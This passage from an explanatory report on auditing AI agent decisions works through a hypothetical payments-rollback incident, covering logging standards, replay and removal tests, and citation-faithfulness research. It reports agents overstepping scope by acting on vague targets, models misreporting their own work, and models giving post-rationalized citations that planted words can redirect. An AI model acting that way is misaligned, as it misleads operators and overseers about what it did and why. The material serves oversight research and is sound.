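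Souza and colleagues also want the graph to show which specific input led an agent to a particular decision. The graph can narrow the candidates to what was in the prompt. But the printing agent's prompt combines scores, earlier decisions and user guidance, and the graph doesn't show which of them affected the choice.

### What current logging conventions leave optional

Companies are more likely to encounter these ideas through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for operations such as invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents. The conventions include separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, as well as fields for settings such as temperature.

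The conventions are still changing, and in April 2026 their status was "Development". According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced separate records for each message with combined fields for instructions, inputs and outputs. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. Two products that both "support OpenTelemetry" may therefore record different things.

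The more serious gap is that a company can follow the conventions and still be unable to reconstruct any of its agent's decisions. For an agent run, the fields required in every case are the type of operation and the provider. Temperature is only recommended. The messages sent to the model are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on.

Recording everything by default can expose private data. For example, the context of a payments agent may contain customers' details, and copying it into a monitoring system gives more people access to those details. One compromise is to keep the full context in a restricted store and put only its fingerprint in the ordinary trace.

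### Who should write the record

Language models can make false statements about their own work, so a log that the model writes can't serve as a check on the model. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant built around this principle. The agent keeps a notebook of what it concluded and why, while the application keeps a separate log of each action, the files it touched and their fingerprints. The agent has no tool for writing to that log.

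The application also labels the evidence that a step touched a file. The label is "observed" if the application recorded the link directly, "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement. The application never upgrades a "declared" label. The same labels would suit the release 418 card, where "the agent opened the runbook" is observed and "the agent followed the runbook" is declared.

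This log has gaps, most of which Brueckner and colleagues report themselves. It doesn't record the software environment the work ran in. It stores only a shortened preview of tool arguments longer than 4 kilobytes, so a long script may be missing from the record of the step that ran it. When the agent runs a command, the application compares the working folder before and after. This comparison can reveal files the command changed but not files it only read, which are the ones that matter for checking what data the agent consulted. The researchers work for the company that makes the product, and they did not evaluate this log in their published comparison with two rivals.

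People may still be able to alter a log that the model can't reach. In *Agent libOS*, a design for software that runs agents, Zhang (2026) concedes that an administrator with direct access to the database can alter the evidence. Zhang also points out that a complete record doesn't prove that an outside service behaved honestly. If the metrics tool reported 4% when the true rate was 0.4%, a complete record would still contain the wrong number. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed reported traces that would reveal tampering. A company can reduce the risk of tampering by sending a copy of each entry, as it is written, to a system that the agent's administrators don't control.

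### Replaying a decision

With a complete trace, an auditor can replay the decision by sending the saved context to the same model with the same settings. If the model repeats a tool call, the software must return the saved result instead of running the tool again. Otherwise, replaying the rollback decision could roll back the live service a second time, or give the model today's error rate instead of the one from 14:09.

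Zhang addresses a related danger in crash recovery. If the connection fails just after the agent orders a rollback, no confirmation arrives and the agent can't tell whether the rollback happened. Zhang's design marks the outcome as unknown, checks for a receipt if the service provides one, and never repeats the order blindly.

Replays of the same context can differ, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry this only makes the same result more likely. A single replay that ends in "ask for more diagnostics" therefore proves little. An auditor needs enough replays to estimate how often the agent recommends a rollback from that context. It makes sense to run them soon, since a provider may withdraw the model.

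### The removal test

Replays with one item missing show whether that item influenced the action. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the action to explain. This should be the decision to roll back, since the wording of the message will vary between runs.
2. Replay the unchanged context several times and record the share of runs that end in a rollback, $p_0$.
3. Remove one item, $i$, along with anything later in the context that repeats it.
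4. Replay the shortened context equally often and record the new share, $p_i$.
5. Calculate the effect, $\Delta_i = p_0 - p_i$, then restore the item and go on to the next.

In the release 418 case, the agent might recommend a rollback in 20 of 20 unchanged replays, in 20 of 20 without the deployment log, and in none of 20 without the engineer's message. The measured effect is then 0 for the log and 1 for the message. But 20 rollbacks in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 86%, so the test could miss a modest influence from the log.

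In step 3, deleting only the engineer's message may not remove the suspicion, because the agent may have written "the duty engineer suspects 418" in its working text after reading it. The tester can also delete everything after the message and let the agent continue from there, but the agent may then make a tool call that it didn't make originally and that has no saved result. If so, the tester needs a test copy of the live system or has to stop the run.

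Removing an item can also affect the agent by leaving a gap in its context. A tool call with no result looks like a fault, and the agent may ask for more diagnostics for that reason alone. Removing an irrelevant item of the same kind tests for this. If the recommendation changes just as often, the effect comes from the gap rather than the missing information.

### Removing many items at once

Testing one item at a time becomes slow when the context is long. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random groups of items and works out each item's contribution from the results. The method divides the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records which sources are kept in each trial, and each source has an even chance of being kept. For each $v$, the method calculates $f(v)$, the probability that the model would produce its original response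 from the remaining context.

They then fit a simple model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

The left side is the log-odds of the response, which are easier to fit with a sum than probabilities because they aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. The weight $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of source $i$. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter.

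This assumption greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, the model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Testing each sentence separately would take 98 runs besides the original, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

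*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the removal of sources one at a time in other ways, such as letting a smaller model discard the sources that probably don't matter. Using a smaller model or keeping fewer sources makes the test faster but less accurate.

ContextCite needs the probability of a given response. Companies that run their own models can calculate this, but hosted services may not supply it. Companies using those services would have to estimate it from repeated runs, which would cancel much of the saving. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on simpler tasks than an agent's. They used two small models to answer questions from Wikipedia and summarize news articles, tasks in which the model reads a text and writes one response.

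### When two records carry the same information

Removal tests can give the wrong answer when the context contains the same fact twice. Suppose that, in a version of the incident without the engineer's message, the agent does rely on the deployment time, which appears both in the deployment log and as a marker on the error graph. The agent recommends a rollback with probability 0.95 if it has at least one of these records and 0.10 if it has neither.

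| Deployment log | Marker on graph | Actual probability of a rollback | Prediction of the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The log and the marker both supply the deployment time, so removing either one alone doesn't change the recommendation. A tester who removes them one at a time will conclude that the deployment time had no influence, even though it was decisive.

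Random removal does better because about a quarter of the trials will lack both records. Fitting ContextCite's sum to the four cases, without the Lasso adjustment, gives each record a weight of about 2.6, so neither looks irrelevant. But a sum can't represent cases where either record is enough. As the last column shows, the fitted model therefore wrongly predicts that losing one record would reduce the chance of a rollback from 0.99 to 0.84, and it underestimates the effect of losing both.

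The problem grows with the number of copies. If five records gave the deployment time, removing one would matter only when the other four were also missing, which happens in one trial out of 16. Each record's weight would fall to about 0.3. In 32 trials, the tester should expect all five to be missing only once, and might easily never see it.

The solution is to test facts instead of documents. A tester can remove every record of the deployment time, or change the time to 11:00 in all of them, and then see whether the agent still blames the release. This requires finding every copy of the time, including indirect ones such as "right after the deploy" in a chat message. Readers can therefore safely interpret the line on the release 418 card that reports a rollback "without the deployment log" only if no other record gave the time.

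Removing one input at a time also misleads when the agent needs two inputs together. If it recommends a rollback only when it has both the error rate and the deployment time, removing either one stops the recommendation. Each then appears to account for the entire decision, and their separate effects add up to more than the effect of removing both.

### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

Many agents attach citations to their statements, which seems to solve the problem of showing what they used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, introduced the term "citation faithfulness" to explain why it may not. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and putting them in the context before the model answers. Under their definition, a citation of a document for a statement is faithful if:

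- the document is among those the model retrieved as context
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

The second condition is citation correctness, which a reader can check by opening the cited document. Most evaluations don't test the third condition, which concerns how the model produced the statement and can't be determined from the document.

Wallat and colleagues tested for a failure they call post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer without using the documents and then finds one to cite. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to give answers with citations, and questions that people had typed into a search engine. After the model had answered from five passages, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", appended it to a different passage, and ran the question again. A bare phrase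 at the end of an unrelated text adds no evidence, so they treated a citation of that passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

When the phrase was planted in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but that figure is the highest of the three rates at which a planted phrase attracted a citation, not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful when nobody has tampered with the documents.

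The gap between 12% and 57% also shows that Command R+ wasn't just matching words, because the same kind of phrase led to far more citations when it was in a passage that already looked relevant.

### Moving a citation with four words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from the answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On the second run, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

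A raw count of such cases could mislead, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without the planted words:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

In the main test, the researchers planted words in passages that the model had not cited for the claim. Removing those words restores the original context exactly, and they had set the model to make no random choices, so the rate without planting is zero by design.

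The control matters much more in another version, where the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they chose the passages this way, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without any planted words. With planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like overwhelming evidence of unfaithfulness without the control.

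The main test gave these results:

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while the last uses other web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the lower rate. A company should therefore measure the rate on its own documents instead of relying on a published one.

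They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The rewards were based on an automatic check of the final answer and, for one agent, also on steps in its search. None showed a detectable improvement in citation faithfulness. One, R-Search, did slightly worse, with a rate 3.0 percentage points higher on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because the training did not penalize the agents for citing the wrong passage.

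The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 9% on Natural Questions. Giving every model the same five passages kept the comparison fair, but these agents normally run their own searches, and the experiment didn't test how they cite documents they have found themselves.

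### What the planted words prove

After the edit, the cartoon passage does contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explains the citation.

It seems weak for the Ledger example, because the planted fragment doesn't mention the film and a much better source was still available. It would be stronger where the four words contain the whole answer, such as a full name or a date, because the edited passage might then support the claim. A further test could plant the same words in a sentence with a different meaning, such as "Heath Ledger plays the piano". If the citation still moved, obedience would not explain the change.

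Even if every flagged case is a true failure, the experiment shows only that matching words can redirect a citation, which is narrower than its name suggests. The original citation may have been faithful, because the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger on the first run. Some of the 86% of citations on Natural Questions that didn't change may be unfaithful, since the model may have already known those answers and cited a suitable passage. The rate therefore measures how easily citations can be redirected, and the share that are unfaithful in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

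The finding still weakens the operator's usual check, which is to open the cited passage and look for the agent's words. Finding them there will reassure the operator, but the agent may have cited the passage only because it contains those words.

### When the answer comes from training data

A language model learns many facts in training, so it can often answer without using the documents in its context. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for Germany's capital. If one document states that the capital is Berlin, the model may take the answer from that document, or it may answer from its training and cite the document because the document supports that answer. The text and the citation are identical in both cases. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, but a reader could see that mistake.

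In some systems, the model writes its answer first and the software then searches for documents to attach as citations, so those documents can't have contributed to the answer. Before relying on an agent's citations, a company should find out when the software adds them.

Removing the document doesn't settle the question either, because the model will probably still answer "Berlin". As with duplicate records, another copy of the fact remains, but this one is inside the model, where the tester can't easily delete it. Changing the document is more informative. If it now gives the capital as Bonn and the model still answers "Berlin" while citing it, the citation is wrong. If the answer changes to "Bonn", the document can determine the answer, although the document and the model's own knowledge may both have contributed when they agreed. Evidence from inside the model, covered later, may help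 with such cases.

The risk depends on the kind of fact. No model could have learned in training that release 418 went live at 14:02, so that detail must have come from the context. But an agent that writes "the runbook recommends a rollback" may be repeating standard engineering practice from its training data that the runbook happens to share.

A tester can check whether an agent used the runbook it cites by changing the runbook's threshold from 1% to 6%, so that an error rate of 4% no longer justifies a rollback. An agent that follows the runbook should change its recommendation or explain why it is departing from the rule. If it still recommends a rollback and cites the runbook, the runbook isn't the source of the advice. The edit should be plausible, because an absurd value such as 900% might make the agent distrust the document.

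Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from its own knowledge should cite itself or give no citation. An operations tool could do this with a label such as "general knowledge, no company source". An operator who sees this label next to "a rollback is the safest first step" knows that the advice doesn't account for the migration in release 418.

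## Stating the assumptions behind a recommendation

The software's trace records every call the operations agent makes, but not what the agent fails to check. For example, the agent never checked whether the database migration in release 418 was reversible. An auditor who already suspects the migration can search the trace for that check and find it missing. Other auditors wouldn't know what to search for, because the trace also lacks thousands of other checks, most of them irrelevant. To find an assumption, someone has to start from the recommendation and work out what it depends on.

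### Five kinds of assumption

| Subject of the assumption | For release 418 | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator wants | Stopping the failures matters more than keeping the release's new features | Ask the operator |
| Facts nobody checked | The migration is reversible | Try to reverse it on a copy of the database |
| Whether the data is current and complete | Errors are still at 4%, and the deployment log covers every service that handles payments | Query again, more widely |
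| Effects of the action | The old version will bring errors down | Try the rollback on a test copy of the service |
| What stays constant | Customers are sending the same mix of payments as before | Compare the traffic before and after, and keep watching |

The agent can confirm with a single check whether the migration is reversible, but the mix of payments can change a minute after the agent checks it. If the operator hasn't written down what they want, the agent can't find it by searching.

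Researchers call a request underspecified if the request and its context don't determine which actions the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that an agent that picks one reading and acts on it is assuming the user's intent. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. "Fix the payment errors" leaves out all four: what counts as fixed, whether customers may lose service in the meantime, which error graph to use, and which team has to agree.

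### A procedure for finding them

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires US intelligence analysts to separate assumptions from evidence in everything they write. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption if it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They must also explain what it would mean for the judgment if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment.

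The linchpin condition keeps the list short. But the directive relies on analysts being aware of their own assumptions, which is a lot to ask of people and perhaps more to ask of a language model. A safer procedure starts from the action and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its thinking:

1. Write down the action and the result it should have.
2. List everything that must be true for the action to produce that result without unacceptable harm.
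3. Mark each item as observed (a tool result shows it), inferred (it follows from observed items by a step someone can write down) or assumed (neither).
4. Record what would refute each item and what an error would cost.
5. Check the costliest unobserved items first, and show the operator any that remain unchecked.

| What the rollback needs to be true | Status | What would refute it | Cost of an error |
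|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are well above normal | Observed at 14:09 | A newer reading near 0.2% | A needless rollback |
| Release 418 caused the errors | Inferred from the timing | Errors that began before 14:02 | Failures continue while the team fixes the wrong thing |
| The mix of payments is unchanged | Assumed | A surge in one type of payment | The same |
| The migration is reversible | Assumed | A failed attempt on a copy of the database | Damaged payment records |
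| The company can do without release 418 for now | Assumed | A security fix in the release | The old flaw returns |

People who know the service should do the second step before any incident, as they did for their lines on the release 418 card. Software can do part of the third step by searching the trace for the tool result behind each "observed" item.

Pu and colleagues use a formula that can help with the last step. They give each missing detail a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning whether the task would fail without it, and for guessability, meaning whether the agent could work it out from context:

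$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The migration might score $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. The mix of payments might score 0.5, since it seldom changes within seven minutes. Pu and colleagues use the formula to choose which details to remove from test tasks, so it gives all failures the same weight. An operations team should also consider the harm, because damaged payment records are much worse than a needless rollback.

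### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support fails

A list of assumptions is of little use during an incident unless it also shows which conclusions depend on each one. AI researchers built programs for this long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each belief. A reason can require some beliefs to be present and others to be absent, as in this simplified entry:

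```
belief:    release 418 caused the errors
requires:  errors rose by 14:09; release 418 went live at 14:02
unless:    the mix of payments changed
```

The "unless" line holds the assumption. The program keeps the belief as long as it has no record of a change in the mix. If a later reading shows a surge of unusual payments, the program withdraws the belief and anything that depends on it alone, such as the recommendation to roll back. It keeps the entry on file and restores the belief if the surge turns out to be a measurement error.

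Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are each enough to support it. The label for "roll back" might be {mix unchanged, migration reversible}, while the label for "switch off the new payment form" might be only {mix unchanged}. An operator who doubts that the migration is reversible can see that the second option doesn't depend on it. Doyle's program maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time, whereas de Kleer's can compare several.

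Agents built on language models usually have nothing comparable. Once the model has written "release 418 caused the errors", the sentence stays in the context even if a later tool result undermines it. Conclusions saved to memory can persist in the same way. The surrounding software could store the reasons for each conclusion, which in the older systems came from the program that did the reasoning. If a language model writes them instead, they need testing like any other rationale.

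### Whether agents notice missing information

Most experiments on agents' assumptions study assumptions about what the user wants. They suggest that models notice gaps in a request more often than they mention them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged about 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question itself, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases.

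Most models were worse at identifying clear questions, so their recognition of ambiguous ones may partly reflect a habit of answering "ambiguous". They asked even fewer clarifying questions when given background passages, apparently because relevant text made a question look answerable. If agents behave the same way, a runbook in the context could make one less likely to ask about the migration. The models tested were older, none newer than GPT-4.1, and they were answering trivia questions rather than operating software.

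Encouraging agents to ask about missing details helps, but not dependably. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents either a full bug report or a summary missing key details, and let them question a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases that needed it when the prompt merely allowed questions, and in 18% when the prompt described them as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. In a separate test where the prompt made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate with the summaries was 89% of its rate with full reports.

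Pu and colleagues found similar variety in newer models. Across models and benchmarks, agents asked questions in anywhere from 0% to 97% of runs. The researchers removed details from 100 tasks that required software tools and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks, but it solved only 47% of the altered ones, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user. The size of the drop partly reflects the test's design, since the researchers chose half of the altered tasks because agents had failed them without the missing detail.

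How available the operator seems also affects how many questions an agent asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy. The answers also improved its results less in the busy condition. A company that tells its agent not to disturb engineers during an incident should therefore expect it to make more assumptions without stating them.

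Simply instructing an agent to ask clarifying questions can work poorly. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) proposes two requirements for a useful question: the answer should affect whether the task succeeds, and the user should be able to give it. "Is the migration reversible?" meets the first requirement, but the operator on duty may not know the answer, so the agent should ask the database engineer.

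### Whether agents take more care when mistakes cost more

An agent could reasonably guess about small matters if it asked about dangerous ones. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents do this on 69 operations tasks, such as rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared production system. Five combinations of agent software and model ran all 2,208 prompts without human approval. A program then checked what had changed in the test environment.

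Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, which is 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted. These errors were most common when the target was vague. Among runs with an action, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

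Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while a larger danger doesn't point to any missing fact. The test covered small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones may be more careful. Even so, a company shouldn't let the agent decide which assumptions are serious enough to report. People can decide in advance which assumptions would cause serious harm if wrong, and the software can block a production rollback until someone has checked them.

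### Checking beliefs against evidence before acting

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, try to catch unsupported beliefs while the agent is still deciding. Their method, SAVER, has a model produce four lines of reasoning in different styles, for example one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence. It selects two that differ in structure. An audit by the model then compares each step with the evidence available at that point and looks for six faults:

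- a missing assumption
- an unmet precondition
- an unjustified inference
- circular reasoning
- a contradiction
- an overgeneralization

For each fault, the audit specifies what a correction must achieve. The model then edits only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds before the agent acts on the result. In one case, the model had estimated an arena's capacity at 3,700 seats without a source, and the repair replaced this with a figure from a retrieved document. For release 418, the audit might flag "a rollback is safe" and require a tool result showing that the migration is reversible.

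On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, 81.36% of SAVER's reasoning traces had no detected faults, compared with 24.89% for ordinary chain of thought. But SAVER edits its reasoning until it passes an audit, and the researchers scored every method with the same audit protocol, so SAVER was likely to score well. Without the repair step, only 33.68% of traces had no detected faults, but the share of exactly correct answers was slightly higher (44.0%, compared with 43.7% with repair). The repairs evidently changed the reasoning much more than the answers.

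Yuan and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", but it shows whether evidence supports each step, not whether the step influenced the answer. A repair could turn a poor rationalization into a well-sourced one. The tests also used small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on question answering and fact-checking. They show that such an audit can find gaps in written reasoning, but not that it would stop an agent from taking a harmful action.

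### Telling the agent that an assumption is false

A tester can test an assumption by replaying the decision with an added statement that the assumption is false. Deleting the assumption, as in the removal test, may not be possible because it may not appear in the context. The tester must use a replay because a false statement given to the live agent could cause real actions or end up in its memory.

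For the migration, the tester adds one sentence to the deployment record and counts the rollbacks. These results are hypothetical:

| Added sentence | Agent that depends on the assumption | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| "The migration in release 418 is reversible." | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| "The migration in release 418 is not reversible." | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
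| "The migration in release 417 is not reversible." | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The effect of the assumption is the difference between the second and third rows:

$$P(\text{rollback}\mid\text{told reversible}) - P(\text{rollback}\mid\text{told irreversible})$$

It is 0.9 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The last row is a control for alarming language. Rolling back release 418 leaves release 417 in place, so the warning about 417 shouldn't matter, and an agent that stopped for it would be reacting only to the words "not reversible". The added sentence also mustn't conflict with other documents, or the agent may disbelieve it.

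If the second agent had written "assuming the migration is reversible", the phrase would be a false attribution. The agent would also be dangerous, because a competent engineer who learned that the migration was irreversible would look for another solution.

The first agent's result is reassuring, but it shows only that the agent takes the fact into account when someone supplies it. The agent may never have considered the migration during the original decision, and its behaviour without the added sentence would look the same whether or not it had.

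### Why a list written on request may be harmless

If the operations agent is asked for its assumptions, it might list that the error metrics are accurate, the deployment log is up to date and the rollback procedure works as documented. No engineer would object to this list, but it gives the operator nothing to act on. The model can write it without identifying anything specific to release 418.

An agent may also make its most important assumption when it interprets the task, and then nothing in its reasoning marks that assumption as a choice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three research agents. One question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When they removed the mention of surgery, the answer shifted largely to bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from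 0.83 to 0.42. Overall, the agents most often gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss of quality either. In three of the four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers without them. Agents may state assumptions mainly when the gap is large, so this doesn't mean that stating them does harm. But an operator shouldn't treat a stated assumption as a sign that the agent has dealt with the uncertainty.

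If the recommendation stays the same when the tester reverses each item on the agent's list, the agent didn't rely on any of them. But an item can pass this reversal test and still be useless to the operator. For example, any sensible agent would stop if told that the error metrics were wrong, but they are almost always right. So the tester should also reverse the items on the service owners' list. If reversing the migration item stops the rollback and the agent's own list doesn't mention the migration, the agent has left out the assumption that the operator most needed to see.

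## Using past cases as reasons

The operations agent supported its recommendation with two earlier incidents: "Releases 371 and 402 showed the same pattern, and a rollback resolved both." A past case offered as a reason is a precedent. The main assumptions behind this one are that the old incidents resemble the new one in the ways that matter and that the archive records them accurately. The agent may also have cited a precedent that had no effect on its recommendation.

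### How an agent finds and reuses cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a problem by reusing solutions to earlier ones. A program stores cases, retrieves the ones most like the current problem, compares them with it, and adapts the old solution.

Agents with memory follow a looser version of this procedure, which Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, set out in general form. The memory holds pairs $(q_i, e_i)$, where $q_i$ is a past task and $e_i$ is what the agent did about it. When a new task $q$ arrives, the software converts its description into a list of numbers, $v(q)$, that represents the content. It then scores each stored task, often by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

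$$\text{sim}(q, q_i) = \frac{v(q)\cdot v(q_i)}{\lVert v(q)\rVert\,\lVert v(q_i)\rVert}$$

The software puts the highest-scoring pairs in the model's context as examples. The trace can record this retrieval completely. Any comparison or adaptation would happen inside the model.

A high score means that two descriptions are alike, but it is a weak guide to whether the same fix will work. An expired certificate that happened to cause payment errors on a release day could easily score higher than a faulty release that an engineer described in unusual words. The earlier decision may also need adapting. If release 402 didn't change the database, copying the June decision for release 418 leaves out the one step that could do damage.

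### What a good argument from precedent contains

Some of the most careful work on using past cases as reasons comes from programs that imitate how lawyers argue from precedent. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that generated arguments for trade secret disputes. HYPO compares cases along "dimensions", kinds of fact that strengthen or weaken one side. One dimension is how many outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret, since each disclosure weakens the claim that it was secret. The more dimensions a past case shares with the current dispute, the more "on point" it is.

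In one example, Crown Industries accused a competitor, Kawneer, of copying its power pack for automatic doors. Crown had already sold the packs to several public stores. HYPO produced an argument in three steps:

1. For Kawneer, it cited *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders.
2. For Crown, it answered that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, many more than Crown had. It also cited *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite 6,000 disclosures.
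3. For Kawneer again, it replied that the people told in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and the people Crown told had not.

HYPO then varied the facts. If Crown's customers had promised secrecy, *Data General* would become the closest case and Crown would have the better argument. This shows a lawyer which fact to investigate first.

The agent's sentence about releases 371 and 402 stops at the first of these steps. Suppose that release 389 was among the 38 archived cases that the search returned but the software left out of the context, and that the archive holds these details:

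| | Release 371 (March) | Release 402 (June) | Release 389 (May) | Release 418 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors began after the release | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Database migration | None | None | Yes, irreversible | Yes, not checked |
| Decision | Rollback | Rollback | Rollback | Pending |
| Outcome | Errors normal within 4 minutes | Errors normal after 50 minutes, just as a bank's outage ended | Old version damaged payment records | Unknown |

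The argument for rolling back release 418 cites releases 371 and 402 as "the same pattern." The error times did match, but the most important difference is that release 418 changed the database and the other two did not. Release 389 also changed the database, and rolling it back damaged records. However, the migration in release 389 was irreversible, and the one in release 418 might not be. The database engineer can determine whether it can be reversed.

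People wrote HYPO's dimensions by hand, and Ashley and Rissland list building and maintaining this index among the method's drawbacks. A company would have to do similar work, because a similarity score doesn't show which facts about an incident matter. The service's owners could list perhaps a dozen such facts, and the software could then fill in a table like this one for every case the agent cites and for the closest case that turned out badly.

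### Decision traces and context graphs

Many company archives couldn't supply such a table, because they record decisions without the circumstances. *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity* (December 2025), by Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, proposes fixing this by having the software that runs agents save a "decision trace" for every run. The traces would be linked by customer, incident, policy and so on to form a "context graph" that people and agents could search for precedents.

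In their example, an agent proposes a 20% discount for a customer whose contract is up for renewal. Today, the customer database would record only "20% discount". A decision trace would record much more:

| Field | What the trace would hold |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Three serious outages, the customer's threat to cancel, and an earlier renewal in which a vice president approved a similar discount |
| Policy | Discounts above 10% need an exception for poor service |
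| Exception | The agent requested one |
| Approval | The finance department granted it |
| Result | 20% discount |

These fields would answer many of an auditor's questions. But Gupta and Garg's list has no field for the decision's outcome, such as whether the customer stayed, so a precedent shows only that someone once approved the action. They write that the graph explains why an action "was allowed to happen". Operators usually want to know why the agent proposed it, and finance's approval doesn't explain why the agent chose 20%.

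Gupta and Garg expect context graphs to become companies' most valuable asset in the era of AI. They argue that startups are best placed to build them, because established vendors store the current state of a record or receive data after the decision. Foundation Capital invests in startups, and the essay contains no measurements.

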